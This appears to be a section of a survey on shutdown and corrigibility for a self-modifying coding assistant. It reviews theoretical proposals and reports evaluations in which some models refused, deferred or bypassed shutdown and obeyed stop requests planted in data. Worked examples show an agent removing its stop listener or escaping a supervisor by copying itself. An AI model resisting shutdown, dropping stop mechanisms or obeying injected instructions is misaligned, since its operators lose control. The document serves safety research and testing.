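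The assistant's actions include those of anything it has started, such as a background job or a second agent. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) count a system as shut down only if it and all its sub-agents have shut down. They also distinguish the system's decision to obey from the shutdown. A system that decides to obey may still fail to shut down if it earlier created a sub-agent that ignores the request.

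The $k$ steps give the system time to wind down. An assistant that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the data unusable, and Carey and Everitt note that directly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that has to stop while constructing a building. If it drops control of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, but if it has to dismantle what it has built, parts of the agent may need to run for days. The operator therefore has to specify both the number of steps and which actions are acceptable during them.

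An assistant that never does anything also satisfies the invariant. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent whose rewards are negative everywhere except in the shutdown state. This agent shuts itself down as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but not very useful. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley therefore asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

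### A switch outside the system, or a system that complies

To stop a system, an operator can rely on a switch that works whatever the system does, or on the system's tendency to comply with a request to stop. With an external switch, a separate supervisor program ends the system's processes and revokes its passwords. The system cannot edit the supervisor, so the switch stays the same from one version of the system to the next.

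Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, points out that such a switch is often easy to build for a limited system. For example, a self-driving car can have an emergency off switch that its actuators cannot damage. Building one is much harder for a system that can create or control new actuators, which in Holtman's view includes any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection. If the assistant has rented a server and started a copy of itself there, the supervisor may stop the original and miss the copy.

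An assistant disposed to comply could stop the copy too, because it knows where the copy is. But this disposition depends on the assistant's prompt, code and weights, which edits can change. No checker can decide, for every possible new version, whether the disposition has survived. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves this with the halting problem. For any program $P$, one can build an agent that misbehaves if and only if $P$ finishes running. A method that could always tell whether such an agent will ever misbehave could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which no method can do. Nayebi shows that a verifier can efficiently check an agent's behaviour over a fixed number of steps, but an agent that passes may still misbehave one step later.

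Soares and colleagues think it unwise to rely on restraint alone. They would rather build a system that has no incentive to resist, because a system smarter than its creators might get around restrictions that seemed very solid to them.

Holtman describes a switch that combines both approaches. An operations centre keeps sending signed messages that permit the agent to pursue its normal goal, and the agent treats their absence as a stop request. Cutting the connection therefore stops the agent. The program that checks the messages runs inside the agent, so Holtman relies on the agent's incentive to protect it. The operator of the coding assistant could run this check in the supervisor instead. If each message expires early enough, the supervisor can stop the assistant by the deadline even if its connection to the operator fails.

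### The requirements for corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. Such a system at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself. To study this in miniature, they consider an agent with a shutdown button and look for a utility function that meets five requirements:

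1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause somebody else to.
4. It has an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The fourth requirement is crucial for a self-modifying system. Every accepted edit produces a successor, so a system that meets only the other four may be stoppable in version 0 but not in any later version.

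### An edit that drops the stop listener

Suppose the coding assistant will run for 100 hours and fix one bug an hour, and its utility is the number of bugs it fixes. There is a 20% chance that the operator will stop it after 50 hours. The command goes through a *stop listener*, a piece of code that waits for the command and then halts everything. This uses a little computing time, so without the listener the assistant would fix 101 bugs in 100 hours. The expected utilities are:

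$$\text{keep the listener: } 0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 50 = 90$$
$$\text{drop the listener: } 101$$

An assistant that maximises expected utility drops the listener. It expects to fix one more bug with the saved computing time and ten more because it can no longer be stopped, so it would make the edit even if that took several hours of work. Thornley proves three theorems about agents that satisfy a few conditions which look harmless. The theorems suggest that such an agent will often interfere with its shutdown button, either by stopping people from pressing it or by getting them to press it, and will accept a cost to do so. According to an earlier abstract of *The Shutdown Problem*, more patient agents will give up more.

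The obvious repair, giving the assistant a bonus of $r$ for complying, can create the opposite incentive. Keeping the listener is then worth $90 + 0.2r$, which exceeds 101 only if $r$ is above 55. But with a bonus that large, an assistant that stops after 50 hours gets more than 105, whereas one that finishes its work gets 100, so it would gain by provoking the operator into stopping it. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent has an incentive to prevent shutdown if the reward for shutting down is too low, and to cause it, perhaps by doing deliberate harm, if the reward is too high.

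Even if the listener used no computing time, the bonus would have to be exactly 50. Any edit that made the assistant faster would make this bonus too low. At double speed, the remaining 50 hours would be worth 100 bugs, twice the bonus.

### Utility indifference

*Utility indifference*, a technique that Stuart Armstrong introduced, adjusts the bonus automatically. Let $U_N$ be the agent's normal utility, $U_S$ a utility that rewards shutting down, and $a$ the action it is considering now, such as installing an edit. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent maximises

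$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if no stop request comes} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if a stop request comes} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no request}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{request}; a].$$

The correction $f(a)$ gives both cases the same expected utility, $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no request}; a]$, so the agent will not give up anything to make a request more or less likely. Once a request comes, $f(a)$ is fixed and only $U_S$ can affect the agent's choice, so the agent shuts down if it still can.

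With this utility function, keeping the listener is worth 100 to the assistant and dropping it is worth 101. The assistant no longer counts the ten bugs it would have gained by avoiding a stop, but it still counts the one it gains from the saved computing time, so it drops the listener. Adding a penalty for failing to halt does not help. Suppose $U_S$ is 0 if the assistant halts when told to and minus one million if it doesn't. For the edit that drops the listener, $f(a)$ is then $101 + 1{,}000{,}000$, which cancels the penalty exactly. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind accepts any loss of its ability to shut down in return for even the smallest gain in normal utility.

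Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists preserving the switch through self-modification as an aim of this research, so the technique fails at one of the things it was meant to do.

It can also lead the agent to arrange its own shutdown, because the agent evaluates its actions as if no shutdown request will come. In an example by Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But the agent can also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. If the arm is built and the button hasn't been pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. By the same reasoning, the coding assistant might arrange to be shut down whenever its work goes badly.

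Carey and Everitt discuss causal indifference, a modification Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent adds its normal utility in a world where the shutdown request is fixed as absent to its shutdown utility in a world where the request is fixed as present. Both utilities count no matter what the agent does, so it gains nothing by influencing the request. With a penalty of 1,000 for failing to stop, keeping the listener is worth $100 + 0$ and dropping it is worth $101 - 1{,}000$, so the assistant keeps it. Causal indifference thus gives the agent a reason to prepare for a stop and to avoid building sub-agents that ignore one, but no reason to keep the operator properly informed.

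### Holtman's agent

Holtman believes that part of the negative result comes from the model Soares and colleagues used, in which nothing can change the agent's reward function. In Holtman's model, the reward function is part of the world, so the agent can lose or rewrite it. The agent then has an incentive to protect that function, including the part that makes it comply, for the same reason that realistic agents preserve their goals.

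Holtman simulated an agent that runs a car factory. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, but after people press a button, the reward for each petrol car becomes −2. People press the button after six steps unless the agent interferes. Without a correction, the agent gave up some production to lobby for a later press. With a correction term similar to utility indifference, it built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric cars, regardless of its lobbying power.

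An outsider could still bribe the agent to delete the correction. The agent refused a bribe of four extra petrol cars but accepted six, and its successor then lobbied to delay the button press. After Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent refused 5,004 cars but accepted 5,006. Holtman's proof of corrigibility therefore assumes a world in which preserving the reward function is always among the agent's best actions.

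The corrected agent also has no incentive to preserve its ability to do the job it is meant to do after the button press. Holtman adds a second term, which penalises the agent before the press if it would lack the means to do this job at some minimum level. This term also made the agent choose a stoppable second assembly line over an unstoppable one. But if the second line makes only petrol engines, the agent has no incentive to choose the stoppable one, because its reward function counts only finished cars. For cases like this, Holtman assumes that advanced agents will have another incentive to keep control of their sub-agents, since they may need to give them new tasks. The fourth requirement therefore depends partly on an assumption, although Holtman counts all five as satisfied.

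### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong studied this in 2016 under the name "safe interruptibility". They suggested training agents with a suitable algorithm, such as Q-learning or a modified version of Sarsa, according to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026).

Both algorithms estimate $Q(s,a)$, the long-run reward of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After the agent receives a reward $R$ and reaches a new situation $s'$, they move the estimate towards different targets:

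$$\text{Q-learning: } R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } R + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Q-learning uses the best action available in $s'$, and Sarsa uses the action $a'$ that the agent actually takes there.

For example, suppose the coding assistant gets a reward of 10 for finishing a job on the payment code and 7 for a job on the documentation. The operator interrupts half of the payment jobs just before the end and makes the assistant wait, for a reward of 0. If we ignore discounting, Sarsa learns a value of about 5 for a payment job, so the assistant learns to avoid the work the operator interrupts. Q-learning still learns a value of 10, because finishing remains the best action at the last step. The modified Sarsa removes the bias by using the action the assistant would have taken without the interruption.

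This works only if the operator sometimes lets the job finish, so that the assistant can learn what finishing is worth. Even then, it only prevents interruptions from distorting what the assistant learns. An assistant that can plan might still work out that removing the listener would let it finish more jobs. Nayebi adds that interruptibility does not ensure that a system is honest or that its successors inherit good shutdown behaviour.

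### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Even a perfectly obedient system is no safer than the requests it receives. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. It might manipulate the person into never asking it to stop. They therefore call a system *shutdown instructable* only if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if somebody requests a shutdown, the system and its sub-agents shut down.
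- **Vigilance:** the person requests a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect to do better by stopping the system than by letting it continue. The system has to ensure this.
- **Caution:** stopping the system never leaves the person worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline.

Caution prevents a system from making itself indispensable. If stopping it would be a disaster, a vigilant person would have no reason to ask.

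A system that meets all three conditions has non-negative expected utility for the person. The person asks the system to stop whenever stopping would be better than continuing, and the system stops. The outcome is therefore at least as good as if the system always stopped, and under the caution condition, always stopping is no worse than neutral.

The definition of obedience covers stop requests that nobody makes in practice. If it covered only actual requests, a chatbot that talked every user out of asking it to stop would count as obedient. A test of the coding assistant therefore has to send stop requests in situations where the operator normally wouldn't.

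Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises the task reward subject to these three conditions. It gives the desired result if some policy satisfies them all, but vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function. If designers knew that function, they could build a system to maximise it and would have much less need for a stop button. In a self-modifying system, vigilance can also fail even if the system remains obedient, because an operator who understood version 0 may not understand version 200 well enough to know when to stop it.

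### Indifference to how long the agent runs

In the example with the bonus, the assistant was neutral about stopping only at one exact value of $r$. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, traces this fragility to the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short run and a long one, any small improvement to the long run makes it prefer the long run. Thornley proposes training agents with incomplete preferences. These agents have preferences between many runs of the same length, but never between runs of different lengths.

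For Thornley, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. Thornley gives an everyday example in which somebody chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where the agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same world many times without remembering how long its earlier runs were. On attempt $i$, the reward for a coin of value $c$ is

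$$\lambda^{\,b - (i-1)/n}\,\frac{c}{m},$$

where $b$ is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, $n$ is the number of possible lengths, $m$ is the most that it could collect in a run of this length, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. Take $\lambda = 0.9$ and two possible lengths. If the agent chose the long run in its first two attempts, the reward on the third is multiplied by 0.9 for another long run and by about 1.11 for a short one. The agent therefore does best to vary its choice. Since it can't remember what it chose before, it has to choose at random.

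In worlds they had not seen in training, these agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality, a measure of how randomly they choose between run lengths. A language model trained in a similar way scored 0.96. The language model collected as much as possible for the run length it had chosen. The grid-world agents did 11% to 18% better than agents with an ordinary reward on how much they collected for their chosen run length. The tasks are simple, and Cullen and colleagues call the results early evidence.

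Thornley argues that such agents will not give anything up to avoid a shutdown, because they act as if they could not affect its probability. According to a footnote, the paper focuses on shutdown and does not address whether an agent keeps its safety measures as it creates new agents and modifies itself. That question matters for the stop listener. Suppose that without the listener the operator could still sometimes stop the assistant by cutting the power, so that runs of 50 and 100 hours both remain possible. Thornley's rule adds the utilities of the two run lengths, ignoring how likely each is. This gives $50 + 100 = 150$ with the listener and $50.5 + 101 = 151.5$ without it, so the assistant drops the listener. As with utility indifference, the assistant has no reason to resist a stop or to preserve the means of stopping it.

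### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi argues that the difficulty lies in combining everything into one reward. In the class of environments Nayebi considers, the agent can switch itself off, which earns 0 from then on. It can also tamper with its reward, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any genuine one. Some states that people consider catastrophic earn the agent a small positive reward. According to Nayebi's no-go proposition, no single reward function can meet all five requirements of Soares and colleagues across this whole class. An agent that maximises such a reward will refuse to switch off whenever continuing would earn more, and will tamper with its reward whenever it can.

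The part about tampering applies only to hedonistic agents, but the part about switching off applies to realistic ones too.

Nayebi's alternative has five separate utilities, or *heads*, in order of priority:

1. wait for human approval before acting;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid large or irreversible effects;
5. do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights chosen so that success at the task can never outweigh a violation of the safety heads. If dropping the listener made the off switch useless, the second head would penalise the edit by more than the extra bug is worth. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy always waits for approval, tells the truth and leaves the switch working. The drawback is that the assistant has to ask the operator before every action.

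For agents that make many decisions and create sub-agents, Nayebi bounds the probability of a failure when the heads are only approximately right. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the weights, with the last one multiplied by the largest possible task utility. One of these margins is at most the fourth weight. Because the first four weights are in descending order, $B_{\max}$ is more than four times the fourth weight, so the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below $1/9$. The theorem therefore covers only agents that give very little weight to anything beyond the next step. Even for these agents, the bound soon becomes useless. With $\gamma = 0.1$, it multiplies the errors by about 1.1 billion after ten rounds.

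The theorem also assumes that every sub-agent inherits the five heads unchanged. In a self-modifying system, this has to be enforced. A fixed checker could reject any edit to the heads, but if the heads are learned models, someone still has to establish that they measure what they should.

### How strong is the case that systems will resist?

Much of this work assumes that capable agents will tend to resist shutdown unless designers take special measures. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that people who use this claim to show that AI threatens humanity's survival need to support it much more strongly. They have to show that it is hard to build a competent agent that will stop on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe.

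The usual informal argument is that survival helps an agent achieve almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would frustrate many of them. The argument therefore also needs assumptions about which goals the agent has and how much weight it gives them.

Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence too thin for such a broad conclusion. In the most comprehensive study, by Schlatter and colleagues, some leading models bypassed a shutdown script to finish a list of maths problems. But this was a single study, the task involved no significant harm, and only one of the thirteen models kept resisting at a high rate after being clearly instructed to allow the shutdown. In a later experiment at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions also told them how to comply.

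Thorstad mainly objects that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anybody has asked it to stop. A dog may want to eat something it has found on a walk and still drop it when told to. A request also carries information. Suppose the coding assistant cares about damage as well as bugs, and infers from a stop request that its next 50 hours of work have a 10% chance of doing damage worth 1,000 bugs. Continuing is then worth $0.9 \times 50 - 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = -55$, so it should stop.

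Other theorems rest on assumptions about which goals training produces. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have led it to perform optimally in training, however it would then behave elsewhere. Thorstad finds this implausible, because current models generalise from what they have learned. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to a theorem by Turner and colleagues, arguing that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values is little guide to what it will actually do.

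If the danger is smaller than people think, some of the solutions may sacrifice too much performance. Thorstad gives Thornley's proposal as an example. In a grid world where the agent can collect more coins by delaying shutdown, an ordinary agent delays it every time, while a neutral agent does so only half the time. The neutral agent's loss can be arbitrarily large if delaying shutdown offers enough coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that they don't measure usefulness in the ordinary sense. They chose their measure because an agent that always prefers the longer run is liable to resist shutdown.

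People who think the shutdown problem is real can reply that a request changes the agent's behaviour only if the agent cares about the harm and draws the right conclusion. Carey and Everitt report that agents designed to learn and serve human preferences may ignore instructions if the person is not fully rational or the agent's initial beliefs are inaccurate. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that giving either the person or the AI more information can make the AI defer less, even when both want the same outcome.

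Thorstad allows that agents might be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, but wants an argument that they will be. Thornley offers some reasons for concern: designers may reward the wrong behaviour, agents may learn the wrong lesson even from the right rewards, nobody can check which lesson they have learned, and they may start working against their designers during training. These reasons make imperfect alignment plausible, but Thorstad would say that an imperfectly aligned agent is still far from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

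The operator of the coding assistant needs a working stop command for much more ordinary reasons, such as a faulty update to the company's website. Thorstad also explicitly sets aside whether a system stays stoppable as it evolves, and a system can lose that property without ever resisting a stop request. A gate that compares only the number of bugs fixed would accept the edit that drops the listener, because the edited assistant fixes 101 bugs instead of 100. This could happen even if the assistant had obeyed every stop request until then.

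## Testing whether a system stops

A gate can reject an edit that removes the stop listener only if it runs a test that the edit fails. The obvious test is to give the assistant some work, tell it to stop partway through, and see whether it does. A model that stops reliably in one setting may carry on in another, so the test's value depends on the tasks, the timing of the interruption and the wording of the request.

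### Stop requests in recorded work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, make such tests out of recordings of agents at work. A recording, or trajectory, holds the agent's instructions followed by its messages and the output of its tools. The test program chooses a position $\tau$ between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is about halfway through the recording, and discards everything after it. It then inserts a stop request and passes the shortened recording to the model under test, which replies as if it were in the middle of the job. The model has four responses to choose from:

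- `TERMINATE`: stop;
- `DEFER`: postpone the stop;
- `REJECT`: refuse it;
- `VALIDATE`: ask for a check of the request's signature.

The signature check lets the model reject fake requests to stop, which somebody could hide in a file or on a web page to sabotage its work. Before the interruption, the model receives a short code that identifies the operator's cryptographic key, and the test program signs each request with that key. If the model answers `VALIDATE`, the program checks the signature and reports the result, and the model gets one more reply. Checking is optional, so a model that stops at once has complied.

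The requests used six wordings, all of which told the agent to stop. One was a plain instruction to stop now. The others gave a reason or a source: an emergency halt by a human overseer, an outage that needed the computing resources, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget.

Biyani and colleagues took 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench; Terminal-Bench 2, whose tasks take place on a command line; and SWE-chat, which contains real developers' sessions with coding agents. They interrupted each at ten positions with each wording, and tested seven models:

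$$7 \times 3 \times 50 \times 10 \times 6 = 63{,}000 \text{ tests.}$$

### How often the models refused

A reply counted as a refusal if it postponed the stop, rejected it or attempted more work on the task. On average, the models refused in 3.6% of tests on Terminal-Bench 2, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The rates varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 27B refused in 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench Verified and 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 refused in at most 0.3% of tests on each of the three collections.

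Refusal rates also depended on how the request was worded. On SWE-chat, Qwen refused 18.2% of the plain requests to stop but 1% of the cancellations, while Kimi K3 refused none of the plain requests but 7.4% of those that mentioned an outage. The worst moment to interrupt varied too. DeepSeek V4 Pro's refusals on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% in the first tenth of the recording to 6.1% in the last, whereas Qwen's on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%. A test suite that uses one wording and interrupts at one moment could easily miss these differences.

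In most refusals on the two benchmarks, the model issued its next command without explicitly refusing. Only 17% of refusals on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench used `DEFER` or `REJECT`, so an operator who searched the logs for explicit refusals would miss most cases.

In the main runs, Biyani and colleagues did not count replies as refusals if they neither stopped nor attempted any work, for example because they were empty or malformed. The operator of the coding assistant should count these replies as failures, since an agent that does nothing in one turn may go back to work in the next. Counted this way, DeepSeek failed to stop in 28.5% of the Terminal-Bench tests, although it refused in 8.5%, and Fable 5 failed to stop in 6.1%, although it never refused there.

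A model may also behave better if it recognises a test. To see how obvious the tests were, two other language models estimated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. On the benchmarks, their average estimates were above 0.9 even before the stop request. On SWE-chat, the average was 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it, close to the 0.81 for a separate set of transcripts from actual use. The models under test may have noticed more or less than these two judges did, but the estimates suggest that the operator would do well to build tests from the assistant's own past sessions.

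### What the signature check changes

Models could check whether a request to stop was genuine, but some refused even after confirming that it was. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the refusals came after the test program had confirmed the signature, and Qwen refused 5.4% of the requests it had confirmed. Most of these confirmed refusals were postponements. For instance, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown on SWE-bench, then deferred it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. In other cases, the model agreed to stop but still chose `DEFER`, which looks more like confusion about the options than resistance.

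Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the same six wordings without a key, a signature or the `VALIDATE` option, with 300 tests per model on each benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, the reported failure rate was 47.5% for Qwen, 29.1% for Kimi and 23.0% for Fable 5. However, they counted every reply other than a stop as a failure in those runs, but not in the main runs. The table therefore also gives the share of all replies that were not a stop, which can be compared across both sets of runs.

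| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Refused, with check | Did not stop, with check | Did not stop, without check | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
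| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Six of the seven models stopped more often when they could check the signature. DeepSeek stopped much less often, perhaps because the longer protocol gave it more ways to produce an invalid reply.

The last column concerns the opposite error, stopping when the agent should continue. Biyani and colleagues hid a copy of the overseer's emergency halt request in data that the agent read during its task, such as a spreadsheet or a code file. The agent should ignore it, but Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Their conclusion that agents with no way to check a request trade one error for the other seems a little too strong, because Fable 5 could tell genuine requests from planted ones fairly well from context alone. It obeyed 96% of genuine requests that had the same wording and no signature, but only one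 of the 32 planted copies. The planted requests all come from runs without the signature check, so it is unclear how much the check would have helped Gemini.

The coding assistant's test suite therefore needs both genuine and fake requests. Genuine requests are needed because an edit that teaches the assistant to distrust instructions in files might also make it distrust its operator. Fake ones are needed because an edit that makes it obey anybody would score well on a suite of only genuine requests.

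### Resistance or unclear instructions?

A separate language model sorted the refusals by the reason the agent gave. On SWE-bench, the agent gave no reason in about half of them. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason, given in 38.6% of refusals, was that the request looked suspicious. Most of those replies came from Qwen, which had rarely used the check in these cases. In 12% to 26% of refusals, depending on the collection, the agent put the task first. Kimi took the warning about the token budget as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

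Researchers dispute whether such behaviour shows a wish to survive. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports experiments with a shutdown script in which some models resisted in up to 97% of trials, even after an explicit instruction not to interfere. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers the simpler explanation that the models had two conflicting instructions and did not know which took priority.

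They tested this in a similar environment, where a model learns that asking for the next maths problem will shut it down. A model counted as complying only if it asked for the next problem straight away. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 episodes with no warning of a shutdown, and in 84% when the instructions said that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply. When the instructions also said that this took precedence over everything else, and explained how to comply, the figure was 100%, even if the shutdown message added that a newer model would replace the current one. With the clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 episodes each. All three models complied every time if the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

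The researchers do not claim that their wording would work everywhere. Grok 4 was the model that kept resisting in the original experiment. According to Thorstad, it resisted in 72% of trials after a first instruction to comply, in 67% after a clearer one, and in 2% when the instruction took priority over any other. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that a model may still work out that staying switched on helps it finish its task, and just give explicit orders more weight. If so, designers would need another such order for every other unwanted behaviour that helps with the task.

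Ambiguity may explain some of the refusals in ShutdownMod as well. The requests were clear, but the instructions listed `DEFER` and `REJECT` as available actions and did not state that a confirmed request overrides the task.

The operator of the coding assistant does not need to settle the question of motives. A few sentences in Gemini's prompt raised its compliance from 7% to 100%, and the assistant may edit its own prompt. An edit to save tokens could remove those sentences without anybody intending to make the assistant harder to stop. The operator could put them in a part of the prompt that the assistant cannot edit, but another edit might still add something that conflicts with them, so the tests remain necessary.

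### What a run without refusals shows

Suppose the true failure rate is $p$ and the operator runs $n$ independent tests. The chance of seeing no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true failure rate were above $3/n$, $n$ independent tests without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time, so $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound on the rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who set it out in 1983. For example, Qwen ignored 32 planted requests without a failure, so its true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%. The operator needs about 300 independent tests without a failure to bring the bound below 1%, and about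 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%.

In ShutdownMod, Grok 4.6 refused none of its 3,000 requests to stop on SWE-bench, and Fable 5 refused none on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-chat, Grok 4.6, Fable 5, Gemini and GPT-5.6-Sol all refused none. If the 3,000 tests were independent, the upper bound on the refusal rate would be 0.1%. But they came from only 50 tasks, with 60 tests per task. If something about one task, such as a half-finished database migration, makes a model less likely to stop, the model may well refuse at several positions in that task and for several wordings of the request. Likewise, an operator can infer little about the next task from 60 obedient replies on an easy one.

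*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the correction for such clusters as a sliding scale. If results within a cluster are unrelated, every test counts in full, and if they always agree, the whole cluster counts as one test. A standard approximation from survey statistics puts numbers on this. With $N$ tests in clusters of $m$ and a correlation of $\rho$ within each cluster, the tests are worth about

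$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Here $N$ is 3,000 and $m$ is 60. If $\rho$ is 0, the tests are worth 3,000 and the bound is 0.1%. If $\rho$ is 0.2, they are worth about 230 and the bound is 1.3%. If $\rho$ is 1, they are worth 50, one per task, and the bound is 6%.

A run without refusals contains no information about $\rho$, because every result is the same, but the other models give some idea of its size. DeepSeek's refusal rate on SWE-bench was 3.6%, with a 95% interval from 1.5% to 6.2% that takes the clusters into account. If the tests had been independent, the interval would have run from about 2.9% to 4.3%. The difference implies that DeepSeek's 3,000 tests gave only about as much information as 240 independent tests. Qwen's refusals on the same benchmark hardly clustered. Adding new tasks is therefore safer than interrupting the same 50 tasks at more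 positions.

The usual ways of calculating an interval can hide the problem. Biyani and colleagues resample whole tasks at random, so if no task contains a refusal, every resample gives zero. Their interval for Grok on SWE-bench is therefore 0.00% to 0.00%, and they warn that this does not establish zero risk. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on simulated clustered data. Only a Bayesian method that models the clusters explicitly gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

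*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that readers cannot tell whether a reported 0% is exact or rounded unless the report gives the number of tests and the rounding rule. For example, GPT-5.6-Sol's rate on SWE-bench rounds to 0.0%, as Grok's does, but GPT-5.6-Sol refused once in 3,000 tests.

The bound also applies only to situations like those tested. In the runs without a signature check, GPT-5.6-Sol obeyed all 50 plain requests to stop on SWE-bench but did not stop for 14% of such requests on Terminal-Bench.

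### Testing before, during and after an edit

ShutdownMod would not catch the edit that drops the stop listener, because it examines a model's reply to a request and the test program supplies the means of stopping. The program also blocks the model's commands, so a reply of `TERMINATE` does not show that any process has ended. A gate for the coding assistant therefore also needs a live test. The test has to start the edited version in an isolated copy of its usual environment, send a stop request through the channel the operator uses, and have the fixed checker watch from outside for anything still acting after the deadline of $k$ steps.

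The gate should run the same suite on the old and new versions, with the same tasks, positions and wordings, so that any difference in the results comes from the edit or from chance. Researchers have used this design to test other kinds of safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) measured models before and after they trained on data they had generated themselves. All of them became less safe, and the losses accumulated from one round to the next. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) compared agents before and after they stored experience from earlier tasks, with the model unchanged. The operator should likewise repeat the stop tests when the assistant's memory has grown, even if its code is the same.

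This kind of comparison can detect a large change, such as the loss of the listener, with a handful of tests. Small changes in the rate of rare failures are harder to detect. Kaur calculates that a clean run of 520 tests is only about 1.3 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, so an edit that doubled the rate would usually go unnoticed.

A test result can also become out of date. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit programs that must check for permission before they act. Some edits saved money by remembering an earlier permission and checking again only when a local version number changed. The edited programs passed every test until the researchers introduced a rule that let somebody further up withdraw permission without changing that number. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept selecting an unsafe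 program because it relied on the old scores, even though the archive contained a correct one. When the researchers refreshed the scores with the new tests, all 48 runs ended with a program that passed them. But on further tests with new combinations of events, only 43 of these programs were fully correct, and three acted without permission.

The coding assistant could fail in the same way. An edited version might save time by reading the `halted` flag only at the start of each job. This works while jobs are short, but if the operator assigns a job that takes an hour, the assistant could keep running for almost an hour after being told to stop. Every change in the environment is therefore a reason to repeat the stop tests, even if the assistant has not edited itself.

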